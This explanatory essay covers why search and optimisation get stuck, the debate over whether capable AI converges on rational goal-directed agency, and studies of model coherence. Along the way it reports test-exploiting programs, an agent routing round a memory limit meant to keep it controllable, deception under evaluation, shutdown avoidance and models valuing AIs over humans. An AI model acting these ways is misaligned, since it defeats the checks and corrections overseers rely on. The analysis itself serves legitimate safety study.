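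Clearing the chat history helped even without parallel agents. The program and the language model stayed the same, so the model's old reasoning had been helping to keep the search stuck. Because a model's proposals depend on everything it reads, clearing the history changes the program's neighbourhood.

Unlike an ordinary restart, fork-and-flush also keeps the good parts of a solution, because each new agent starts with all the files the previous agent produced. It can then change the approach without redoing the work.

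#### What agents do after progress stops

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems that evolve programs, including OpenEvolve. The runs covered 16 mathematics and programming tasks with five language models, and each lasted 100 steps. A run typically made a few large gains and then stopped improving, and most of its steps produced programs that contributed nothing to the final one. In the median run on a mathematics task, only six steps separated the best program from the starting program.

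The systems also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five steps before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. All four systems repeated themselves in this way, so keeping a population of programs did not prevent it.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to improve the score. To find out how much the later steps contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned only their settings, using a standard optimisation method and 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while an earlier program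 reached 0.886 after tuning.

That run was stuck for an unusually simple reason. It had already produced a program whose structure could score much better, but it hadn't found the right numerical settings. A conventional optimiser was better at finding them, which suggests using the language model for structural changes and methods that need less compute for the settings.

### A poor solution or a flawed test?

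A search can also go wrong by finding a high score that doesn't reflect real quality. A stuck search needs a different starting point or larger steps, but when a search exploits a flawed test, the test needs to be improved, because further searching may only find more ways to exploit it.

Random error alone can produce misleading scores. Suppose every program an agent writes has a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 100 programs will score about 82.5 per cent on average, and the best of 1,000 about 83.2 per cent. The agent's best score rises as it tests more programs, even though all the programs are equally accurate.

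Toledo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Kaggle competitions. Agents chose programs by their scores on validation data, which they could use during the search, while medals depended on separate test data. AIDE's validation results kept improving over the 24 hours, but its test results levelled off and even fell slightly.

The researchers then chose each agent's final program by its test score, which a real competitor couldn't do, and medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For tree search and evolutionary search, this removed the entire disadvantage of using validation scores, so these agents had found better programs but submitted the wrong ones. For the greedy agents, it removed more than 60 per cent, so misleading scores had probably also sent their searches in worse directions. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, instead of one, recovered about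 10 percentage points.

Pelleriti and colleagues found the same problem in programming contests. When they rescored programs on the contests' private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems examined. On one problem, a program's public score improved while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

A program can also exploit a mistake in the test, for example by returning an answer that the scoring code wrongly accepts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews new programs and rejects any that exploit such mistakes. This reduces the problem, but the reviewer may miss some cases.

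Mathematics sometimes allows a much stricter check. In the matrix problem, a method that was only approximately right could have scored well through rounding errors. Novikov and colleagues therefore rounded every number in each proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before testing whether the method was exactly correct. For Google's data centres, where no such proof was available, they tested a new scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, they found that the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

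Many research questions have no reliable automatic test. Schlak (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Zitong Yang for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* in Der Spiegel. Yang considers verification the main obstacle to autonomous AI research. He argues that if a system can't tell whether its latest result is good, its self-improvement loop may stop after the first round.

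## Must a capable optimiser become a rational agent?

A capable optimiser need not become a rational agent, though it faces some pressure to become more rational. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, which gives its designers, and sometimes the agent itself, a reason to correct the inconsistency. Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. It does more to stop an agent from cycling through the same states than to help it escape a local optimum.

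The AI researcher David Krueger coined the name *convergent rationality thesis* for the claim that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. A rational agent here is one that maximises expected utility. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), Krueger doubts that the claim holds for every kind of AI, and admits that he hasn't stated it precisely enough to call it a thesis.

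### How the argument works

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. Part of his case is that such systems tend towards rationality:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising an expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return.
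2. Competition, the agent's designers or the agent itself tends to remove the causes of such losses.
3. The more capable an agent is, the more of these losses it can find and prevent.
4. Capable agents therefore come closer and closer to maximising expected utility.

The first step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and that others later extended. The theorem starts from axioms that reasonable preferences should satisfy. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* points out that an AI that evolved in some complicated way need not obey such axioms. Omohundro therefore restated the argument in terms of what an agent loses by violating them.

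Circular preferences are the simplest case. Suppose a traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city they prefer to the one they are in. After three rides, the traveller is back at the start and $150 poorer. This version comes from *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

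Inconsistent probabilities can cost money too. If an agent assigns a 60 per cent chance to rain and a 60 per cent chance to no rain, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whether or not it rains.

The *Allais paradox* is less obvious. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Let u be the utility of a prize, with u($0) = 0. The first preference means that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m). Multiplying both sides by ten gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utility function can satisfy both preferences.

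Arbital shows how this could lose someone money. The person holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a random number from 00 to 99 is 90 or higher. They pay a cent to exchange it for one that pays $5 million if the number is 91 or higher. The first digit then turns out to be 9. The original ticket would now certainly pay $1 million, while the new one has a 90 per cent chance of paying $5 million, so they pay another cent to switch back. They have now spent two cents and hold the ticket they started with. If the first digit is anything else, both tickets are worthless and they have wasted one cent.

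Someone who foresaw the second exchange could simply refuse the first. That would prevent the loss without making the underlying preferences consistent.

### How far the claim goes

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become rational agents whatever their initial design. He later called rational behavior "a kind of attracting subspace" among self-improving intelligences. In hill-climbing terms, rational agents would have a very large basin of attraction.

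He doesn't expect perfect rationality in practice, because it takes too much computation. When computation is very scarce, he argues, the best possible design may be one that always takes the same action. As computation increases, the best design becomes one that responds to what it senses, then one that learns, then one that plans with a model of the world, and eventually one that redesigns itself. In a simple environment, the later stages may never be worth the extra computation, which is one reason insects persist alongside mammals.

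A narrower claim on Arbital is that strong and general optimisation should remove behaviour that is plainly worse than "clearly visible alternatives", though smaller inconsistencies may remain. For example, an agent might give a mathematical statement a probability of 0.5, then think of a lemma that would help prove it, and give the statement and the lemma together a probability of 0.7. Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, so a person who wrote down both numbers would have caught the inconsistency.

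According to Arbital, people should not be able to predict a large and damaging inconsistency in an agent. If they could predict it with little effort, the agent could too, and would have a reason to correct it.

Arbital allows for exceptions. An inconsistency that does the agent no harm may not be worth fixing. A training method might produce a capable agent but always miss a particular flaw, though the flaw would last only if the agent also missed it when improving itself. Engineers might also run fixed algorithms with enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents.

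### Being stuck is different from being incoherent

Hill climbing with a fixed objective never returns to a state it has left, because every move raises the score, so an agent that chose this way would not buy all three taxi rides. But the search can still stop at 000 in the three-bit example, which scores 5, even though 111 scores 8.

An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior is coherent in a fuller sense, because it maximises expected utility exactly under its own probabilities. It can still follow a terrible policy forever, because almost every alternative looks ruinous under its prior.

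Incoherent agents can also do better than coherent ones. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and wastes $150 riding taxis in a circle is richer than a perfectly consistent person who turned down the same job because of a false belief about it.

When a neural network misses the global minimum, or a program search levels off too early, that is evidence that the system performs suboptimally, but much weaker evidence that its preferences are inconsistent.

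In both problems, optimisation can remove a flaw only if it compares the flawed behaviour with something better. By the hill climber's own objective, 111 is better than 000, so staying at 000 is in one sense a mistake. But the search never scores 111, because 111 is outside the neighbourhood of 000. Arbital's condition that the alternative be clearly visible has a similar effect.

### Which flaws selection leaves in place

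Omohundro tells of a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the world had always been full of such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. But bumpers were not part of the bird's evolutionary past, so selection had not removed the flaw.

Economic competition has the same limitation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, accepts that competitors put pressure only on flaws they are currently exploiting.

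Even a flaw that causes losses every day can persist if no series of improvements leads away from it. Suppose an animal overestimates both the food at a distant site and the danger of going there by a factor of two. The errors cancel out when it decides whether to make the trip. Correcting only the food estimate would make it stay home too often, and correcting only the danger estimate would make it travel too often. Correcting both would leave these decisions unchanged and improve others, such as how much food to store for winter.

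If each correction needs its own mutation, the animal is at a local optimum caused by reciprocal sign epistasis. A population might still cross the fitness valley by chance, or bypass it through another mutation.

The losses may also be too small to matter. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 5* that people buy overpriced extended warranties, but rarely lose money again and again to blatant tricks. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would face little pressure to become fully rational. Armstrong and his co-authors add that members of a group might all agree to give up some individual rationality to keep the group together.

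Human history suggests that the pressure towards coherence acts slowly. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, observes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She warns against applying this directly to AI, because well-designed computers have done things that humans took a very long time to evolve the ability to do. Evolution may also have favoured some apparent inconsistency, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

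### What training rewards

Krueger's main example of a capable system that isn't rational is an ordinary classifier. Suppose some labels in a dataset are random, so no classifier can exceed 90 per cent accuracy. If the classifier could change the test so that every example belonged to the same class, it could score 100 per cent. An agent whose goal was accuracy would want to do this. In Krueger's experience, classifiers trained by gradient descent don't do it even when they have the opportunity.

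One explanation is that gradient descent adjusts a classifier to predict the labels it receives, and normally doesn't reward it for influencing which examples come next. Adding computing power doesn't change what gradient descent rewards.

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the consequences of its actions, so it should create more pressure towards rationality. But it can only strengthen behavior the agent tries. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection in an exchange with Alex Turner. Turner had proved, for a simplified class of environments, that the optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep many options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

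Ngo replied that real training doesn't produce optimal policies. He thought a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck in a local optimum early on and never form the concept of a goal. Even an intelligent agent might remain stuck in a local optimum in how it thinks about *instrumental goals*, such as gaining money or power, which help with almost any other goal, and lack the kind of thought that large-scale ambition requires.

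Turner at first argued that researchers needed to understand optimal policies before they could understand other policies. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring Ngo's advice had made his work much less useful. Neither ran an experiment to test how long such an agent would stay stuck.

Training can also produce a rational agent without anyone intending it. Suppose a network must give routes between any two of 1,000 towns. A complete list would need 999,000 entries, one for each pairing of start and destination. A map and a method for searching it would be far more compact. If gradient descent finds the compact solution more easily, it may build a network that does its own searching, which researchers call an *inner optimiser*. Krueger thinks this account is broadly correct, though he has doubts about convergent rationality in general.

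### What designers want

Designers have a reason to remove inconsistencies that cost them money, even if the AI is consistent by itself. Grace gives the example of someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Between them, they have paid $2 more than they needed to, so the owner would want to change the AI's preferences.

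But designers may also want to keep an AI less rational than it could be. Krueger suggests that rationality is largely a design choice, because engineers can make a system care only about the near future or restrict the hypotheses it can consider. These limits could help people keep control of a very capable system. For example, an AI that cares only about the next day has no reason to begin a scheme that would take a year to benefit it.

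If the convergent rationality thesis is true, such limits may fail. Krueger recalls an agent without memory that learned to store information in its surroundings. OpenAI researchers believed they saw something similar in a simulated robot with no internal memory, which sometimes seemed to store information in the position of its arms. Training had evidently rewarded a way around the limit, which doesn't require the agent to have understood the limit or decided to evade it.

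Many researchers who expect future AI to be rational think people will deliberately build it that way to help them achieve their own goals. Krueger's thesis is about a separate case, in which systems become rational without anyone planning it. He thinks deliberately building goal-directed agents is the larger danger.

### Can an agent redesign itself out of a local optimum?

An agent that plans ahead can cross a valley where hill climbing would stop. Suppose the eight strings in the three-bit example are possible designs for the agent, the score of a design is the reward it earns per step, and the agent can change one bit per step. Over n steps:

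- Staying at 000 earns 5n.
- Going through 100 and 110 to 111 earns 4 + 3 + 8(n − 2), which equals 8n − 9.

Crossing the valley is therefore better if the agent cares about more than three steps. If it can rewrite all three bits at once, it doesn't have to accept a temporary loss.

This is why Omohundro expects self-improvement to succeed where evolution fails. A self-improving system can look for flaws that no competitor has exploited yet, and it could correct both of the animal's misjudgements together. He expects this only if the repair does not take too many resources.

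However, the agent has to judge the new design by its own current beliefs and goals. A commenter on Krueger's post describes an agent that is rational except for an unshakeable belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). When this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to write in the belief, because it assumes that any competent reasoner will find out that 51 is prime. The successor instead works out that 51 is not prime, so the error disappears without the original agent noticing.

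Even this escape could fail. If the agent checked its successor's answers against its own, it would mistake the correct answer for a bug.

An agent with a dogmatic prior is in a much worse position. Suppose it is about 99 per cent sure that any departure from its policy π will bring a reward of 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects a successor that explores to earn about 0.01 at most. If π earns 0.3 on average, the agent will prefer a successor that also follows π, or no successor at all. Even starting work on a successor would depart from π, unless π happens to include building one.

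The belief about 51 doesn't affect how much the agent values a successor that reasons well. The dogmatic belief does, because it concerns what happens to anyone who acts differently. The agent therefore rejects exactly the successors that could discover the mistake. Self-modification lets an agent take very large steps through the space of possible designs, but the agent still uses the same faulty beliefs to choose those steps.

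Agents may also change their preferences. Omohundro expects them to protect their goals in most cases, because an agent with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. He mentions an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge even when that would harm it, and revealing this desire to others. The commenter on Krueger's post describes the opposite case, an agent that hates to see a particular random-looking string in print. Nobody would print the string except to blackmail the agent, so it has a reason to build a successor that doesn't care.

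### Limits that self-improvement may not cross

Krueger suspects that agents become more rational only up to a point. He compares this to the *ordinal numbers*, which extend counting past the finite numbers, starting with ω. Repeatedly adding 1 to 0 never reaches ω, but an agent that started at ω could get to ω + 1 in one step. Similarly, some forms of reasoning may be available only to agents that already have them. Krueger acknowledges that rationality isn't really a single scale.

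His example from decision theory is *Newcomb's problem*. A reliable predictor presents an agent with two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. *Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the action that causes the best result, so it recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already inside them.

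If such an agent can modify itself before the prediction, it has a reason to become an agent that takes only one box, because the change would cause the predictor to put in the $1 million. Once the predictor has made its prediction, the agent has no such reason, so it changes how it will respond to future predictions but not to past ones. An agent that had followed a different theory from the beginning would get the $1 million in both cases.

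Philosophers still disagree about whether taking one box is rational. Krueger sees the example as evidence for both sides, because the agent wants to change its way of reasoning but can't fully adopt the alternative. He thinks random changes and selection might get AI systems past limits that deliberate self-improvement would not cross.

### Why an agent might refuse to improve

A less rational agent may have good reasons to stay as it is. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh note that an agent gets only part of the benefit of rationality, because calculating every expected utility would take too much computation. They also point out that changing could be dangerous, because an expected-utility maximiser sacrifices anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. If a person valued friendship, honesty and leisure but forgot to write down leisure,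 a maximiser with that person's list would give up all leisure for a tiny improvement in the other two. An agent that doesn't understand its own values well might prefer to avoid this risk.

Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent agent should want to reform. To stop riding in circles, the traveller has to give up one of three preferences. The traveller's desire for money is a reason to give one up, but the three preferences alone don't determine which. Grace guesses that such agents often do want to change, and that how they change depends on their design.

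Peter Salib makes a different objection in Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. There is currently no reliable way to ensure that an AI more capable than its creator will share its creator's goals, so an AI that built such a successor would risk creating a powerful competitor.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 50 units of its goal if it doesn't build a successor. A more capable successor would achieve 100 units if it shared the goal and 0 if it didn't. The AI should build the successor only if the chance of a shared goal is above 50 per cent. If the successor could achieve 1,000 units, the AI should accept any chance above 5 per cent.

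Omohundro argues that a capable AI would find a way round any barrier to self-improvement. If its designers made it feel revulsion at changing its own code, for instance, it could build another program to do the modified computation. This doesn't answer Salib's argument that the AI itself may not want to build the successor. But humans have the same reason not to build AI systems more capable than themselves, and they are trying to do so anyway. The risk is also smaller for minor repairs, because an AI could probably check that a change had removed a circular preference and altered nothing else. Checking a new design would be much harder.

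### Does maximising expected utility mean having goals?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputes that coherence implies dangerous, goal-directed behaviour. He points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action, and define U(h, a) as 1 if a is what the agent's policy would do after h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets the highest possible utility at every step, even if it only makes a robot twitch on the floor.

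Someone who pays for a trip to Paris and then pays to come home ends up where they started, but they aren't necessarily irrational, because they may have wanted the round trip. If preferences can be about entire histories, observers can't prove from behaviour alone that an agent is incoherent. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, coherence is consistent with any behaviour, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed.

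Shah still thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he denies that the theorems prove it. An argument for goal-directed AI needs a further premise, such as that training rewards outcomes. Defenders of the coherence argument often rely on this premise when they reply that training that grades results would penalise an agent for running in circles, even if some strange utility function could justify the behaviour. This is reasonable for many kinds of training, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

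Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely without completely ruling out any behavior. Grace also argues that an agent may be in internal conflict even if an observer could explain everything it does.

She illustrates this with an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and still can't attend morning classes. If the assistant wants a better membership and more money for its owner, but weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change. An observer could also suppose that it simply wanted this series of purchases.

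Grace expects such changes to make an agent more goal-directed. An assistant that stopped valuing money inconsistently would probably want much the same things as before and waste less getting them. It would be unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of purchases.

Ngo objects that nobody has satisfactorily explained what these internal preferences are. He compares expected utility to health points in video games. Real health has something to do with how much damage a person can take, but trying to maximise health points would mislead a surgeon designing an artificial liver. Theorems about utility may be equally unhelpful for understanding how an AI thinks. If researchers can identify preferences only by observing behavior, Grace's answer to Shah is much weaker.

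### A basin or a flat plain?

One commenter on Krueger's post compares possible systems of goals and values to points on a plain, with dangerous zones scattered across it. According to the convergent rationality thesis, the plain slopes down towards rational agents that pursue goals, but the commenter thinks it is flat. If so, nothing systematically draws an AI into a dangerous zone, but any change to its values could take it into one, so an AI that starts in a safe place should avoid changing them.

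The reply included the example of the agent that believed 51 was prime and other cases of agents that would reform themselves. The commenter found these examples helpful and listed six exceptions to the claim that there is no systematic force.

Grace and Shah reached a position between the two pictures. In their discussion of her reply, Grace distinguished agents with weak or conflicting goals from agents that pursue goals consistently. Shah agreed that weak goals could be expected to become strong ones, though he didn't know how powerful the effect would be. He thinks the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, is less well supported. On this view, there is no pressure towards rationality on systems without goals, such as a route planner that finds the best road but has no goal of getting anyone to take it. There is some pressure on systems that already have weak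 goals, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

### Dangerous without being very rational

Krueger emphasises that a system doesn't have to be very rational to be dangerous. A system whose goals covered only the next million years would be arbitrarily limited, but could still be extremely good at achieving them. AI systems could keep many human-like biases and still outcompete people if they thought much faster and were skilled at the things that bring power.

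Krueger's most extreme example is a machine with no goals or plans. It can turn any matter on Earth into copies of itself, and the total mass of the copies doubles every minute. Starting from a single gram, it would take 93 doublings to exceed the mass of the Earth. Leaving aside the difficulty of spreading across the planet, Krueger estimates that the machine would almost certainly consume the Earth in less than a day. It would need no model of the world, and it would be just as dangerous to people whether or not its preferences were coherent.

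## Do more capable AI systems behave more coherently?

More capable language models rank outcomes more consistently than weaker ones do, but their errors don't reliably become more consistent. Superhuman Go programs also had a serious weakness that people could learn to exploit. These findings don't conflict, because consistent preferences, consistent errors and resistance to exploitation are different properties.

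If AI systems become rational as they become more capable, circular preferences and exploitable flaws should become rarer, and researchers can look for both. Many people who accept this argument also expect a capable system that goes wrong to do so systematically, like an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers can therefore also measure what share of a system's errors is random.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

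Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if the attempts are right on average and differ only at random.

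Suppose two models each attempt a programming task many times, and four automatic tests check each attempt. If a model passes a test with probability p, its bias² on that test is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The model's overall bias² and variance are the averages of these values over the four tests.

| | Pass rates on the four tests | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
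| Model A | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |

Both models fail a quarter of the tests, but Model A always fails the same one. On a programming task, error-incoherence is the chance that another attempt would pass the same test after a randomly chosen failure. That chance is zero for Model A and three in four for Model B.

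### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the probability of each answer.

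Across all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much more incoherent.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging three answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence from 75 to 50 per cent. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't return to an earlier state and try again.

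Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

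The paper also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, by intelligence. Six other people ranked the same entities by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. Because the survey relied on the judgments of 11 people, it is better evidence of how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent" than of how intelligence works.

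### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to copy an optimiser that went downhill on a bowl-shaped function of four variables in steps of equal length. The networks, which had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured how far from the minimum it ended up.

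Larger networks had lower errors, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

A bowl-shaped function has no local minimum apart from the global one, so the function could not have trapped the networks. The smaller networks stalled because they predicted their steps badly and could no longer follow the right path, though this looks like getting stuck in a local optimum. Stalling also reduced their variance, which made their errors look more coherent.

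### Is random error the same as incoherence?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the usual sense. Under that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it makes hardly any errors, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that a deceptive model could behave well while people measure it, whatever its remaining errors looked like.

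Random behaviour can be optimal, as a commenter on the post notes. In rock, paper, scissors, the safest strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A measure that compared each move with one fixed target would count this randomness as variance.

Under this measure, models can become less coherent even as they get better at staying on task for longer. Another commenter finds it odd to suggest that capable agents become less coherent, since AI companies are competing to build models with that ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any slip ruins it, and a single test checks the result. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the task in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, the completion rate is 90 per cent. All the failures are random slips, so error-incoherence equals the completion rate and rises from 37 to 90 per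 cent as the model becomes more dependable.

In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the Hot Mess researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and one of them proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent, and that the effect of longer tasks is their most robust finding.

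They still think the measure matters. AI companies work hard to reduce total error but don't deliberately train for a particular mixture of bias and variance, so the mixture might indicate how more capable systems will fail. A commenter supports this by arguing that if training produced a highly capable optimiser with the wrong goal, it should usually fail in the same way each time, because it would be able to achieve its goal. Mostly random errors are therefore some evidence against that outcome. The commenter considers this evidence extremely weak, which seems right for experiments on question-answering, programming and small networks.

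#### Other explanations for the effect of length

One commenter calls the result about longer tasks obvious because harder tasks lead to more mistakes, but more mistakes need not raise error-incoherence, since a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. If Model B's pass rate fell from 75 to 25 per cent on every test, its error-incoherence would also fall from 75 to 25 per cent. On the programming problems, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions, so failures in longer runs were more likely to be avoidable by trying again.

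*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, on many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning might justify only one or two of the answers, while a long chain could justify any of them. Attempts with longer reasoning would then vary more, whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that agents fail on long tasks mostly because they lose track of instructions they read much earlier. It distinguishes this from failing to look for necessary information and from having badly calibrated values. The post proposes, but doesn't run, a test in which researchers repeat the relevant instruction just before the agent decides. If the agent then acts correctly, its values were probably fine and it had lost track of the instruction.

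### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Theoretical arguments for coherence concern preferences, which *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied more directly. The researchers asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a list of 500 outcomes that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get a probability for each choice.

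They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single utility scale. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most choices well, the model's preferences are close to a consistent ranking.

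The scale fitted larger models better, and their preferences were firmer and less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle. Deciding each choice by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent of groups, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

This supports part of the argument that capable systems become more coherent. Many inconsistencies could still remain, since 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, and if 1 per cent of those groups were cycles, there would be about 207,000 cycles.

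Mazeika and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models have developed value systems of their own, and they report cases where models valued AIs above humans. But they mainly asked models to state preferences, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently when answering short questions may not act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

### What tests of consistency leave out

Averaging over both orders can also hide a weakness. If a model always chooses whichever option comes first, its answers cancel out and it appears indifferent. But a trader who controls the order could repeatedly sell it new items for a cent each by always listing "buy" before "keep". The model would lose money without having a circular preference about the items themselves.

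*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether models choose consistently and whether they ignore economically irrelevant features of a question. It finds that when language models choose between risky investments, their choices are highly transitive and every model passes the test of preferring more to less, as a textbook rational agent would. Its six consistency checks don't include an actual money pump, a series of paid trades like the circular taxi rides.

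The models' attitudes to risk also differed enough that they would choose different investments. Consistency restricts how an agent's preferences fit together, but agents with quite different preferences can each be consistent.

Expected-utility maximisation also requires more than a consistent ranking of definite outcomes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models against the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Completeness and transitivity produce a ranking, while continuity and independence concern how an agent should treat gambles. Someone who makes the usual choices in the Allais paradox can have transitive preferences and still violate independence.

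*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) questions whether the theory behind the standard tests applies to language models. Economists designed these tests for a single person choosing goods within a budget, so researchers testing a language model have to treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

Training may also make models consistent for reasons unrelated to their capability. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a single score. A group's choices can be circular. If three users rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Single scores can't represent this cycle, so the reward model has to turn it into a ranking or a tie, and the language model then learns from those scores.

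The survey describes newer training methods that allow such cycles. When it appeared in March 2026, no study had applied the standard consistency tests to models trained with these methods. If those models also became more consistent as they grew, that would be better evidence that capability itself makes models more consistent.

### Superhuman Go programs with a lasting flaw

Go programs provide a separate test, because an opponent can try to exploit them directly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then a leading Go program. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by tricking it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs they had not trained against, and human experts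 could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

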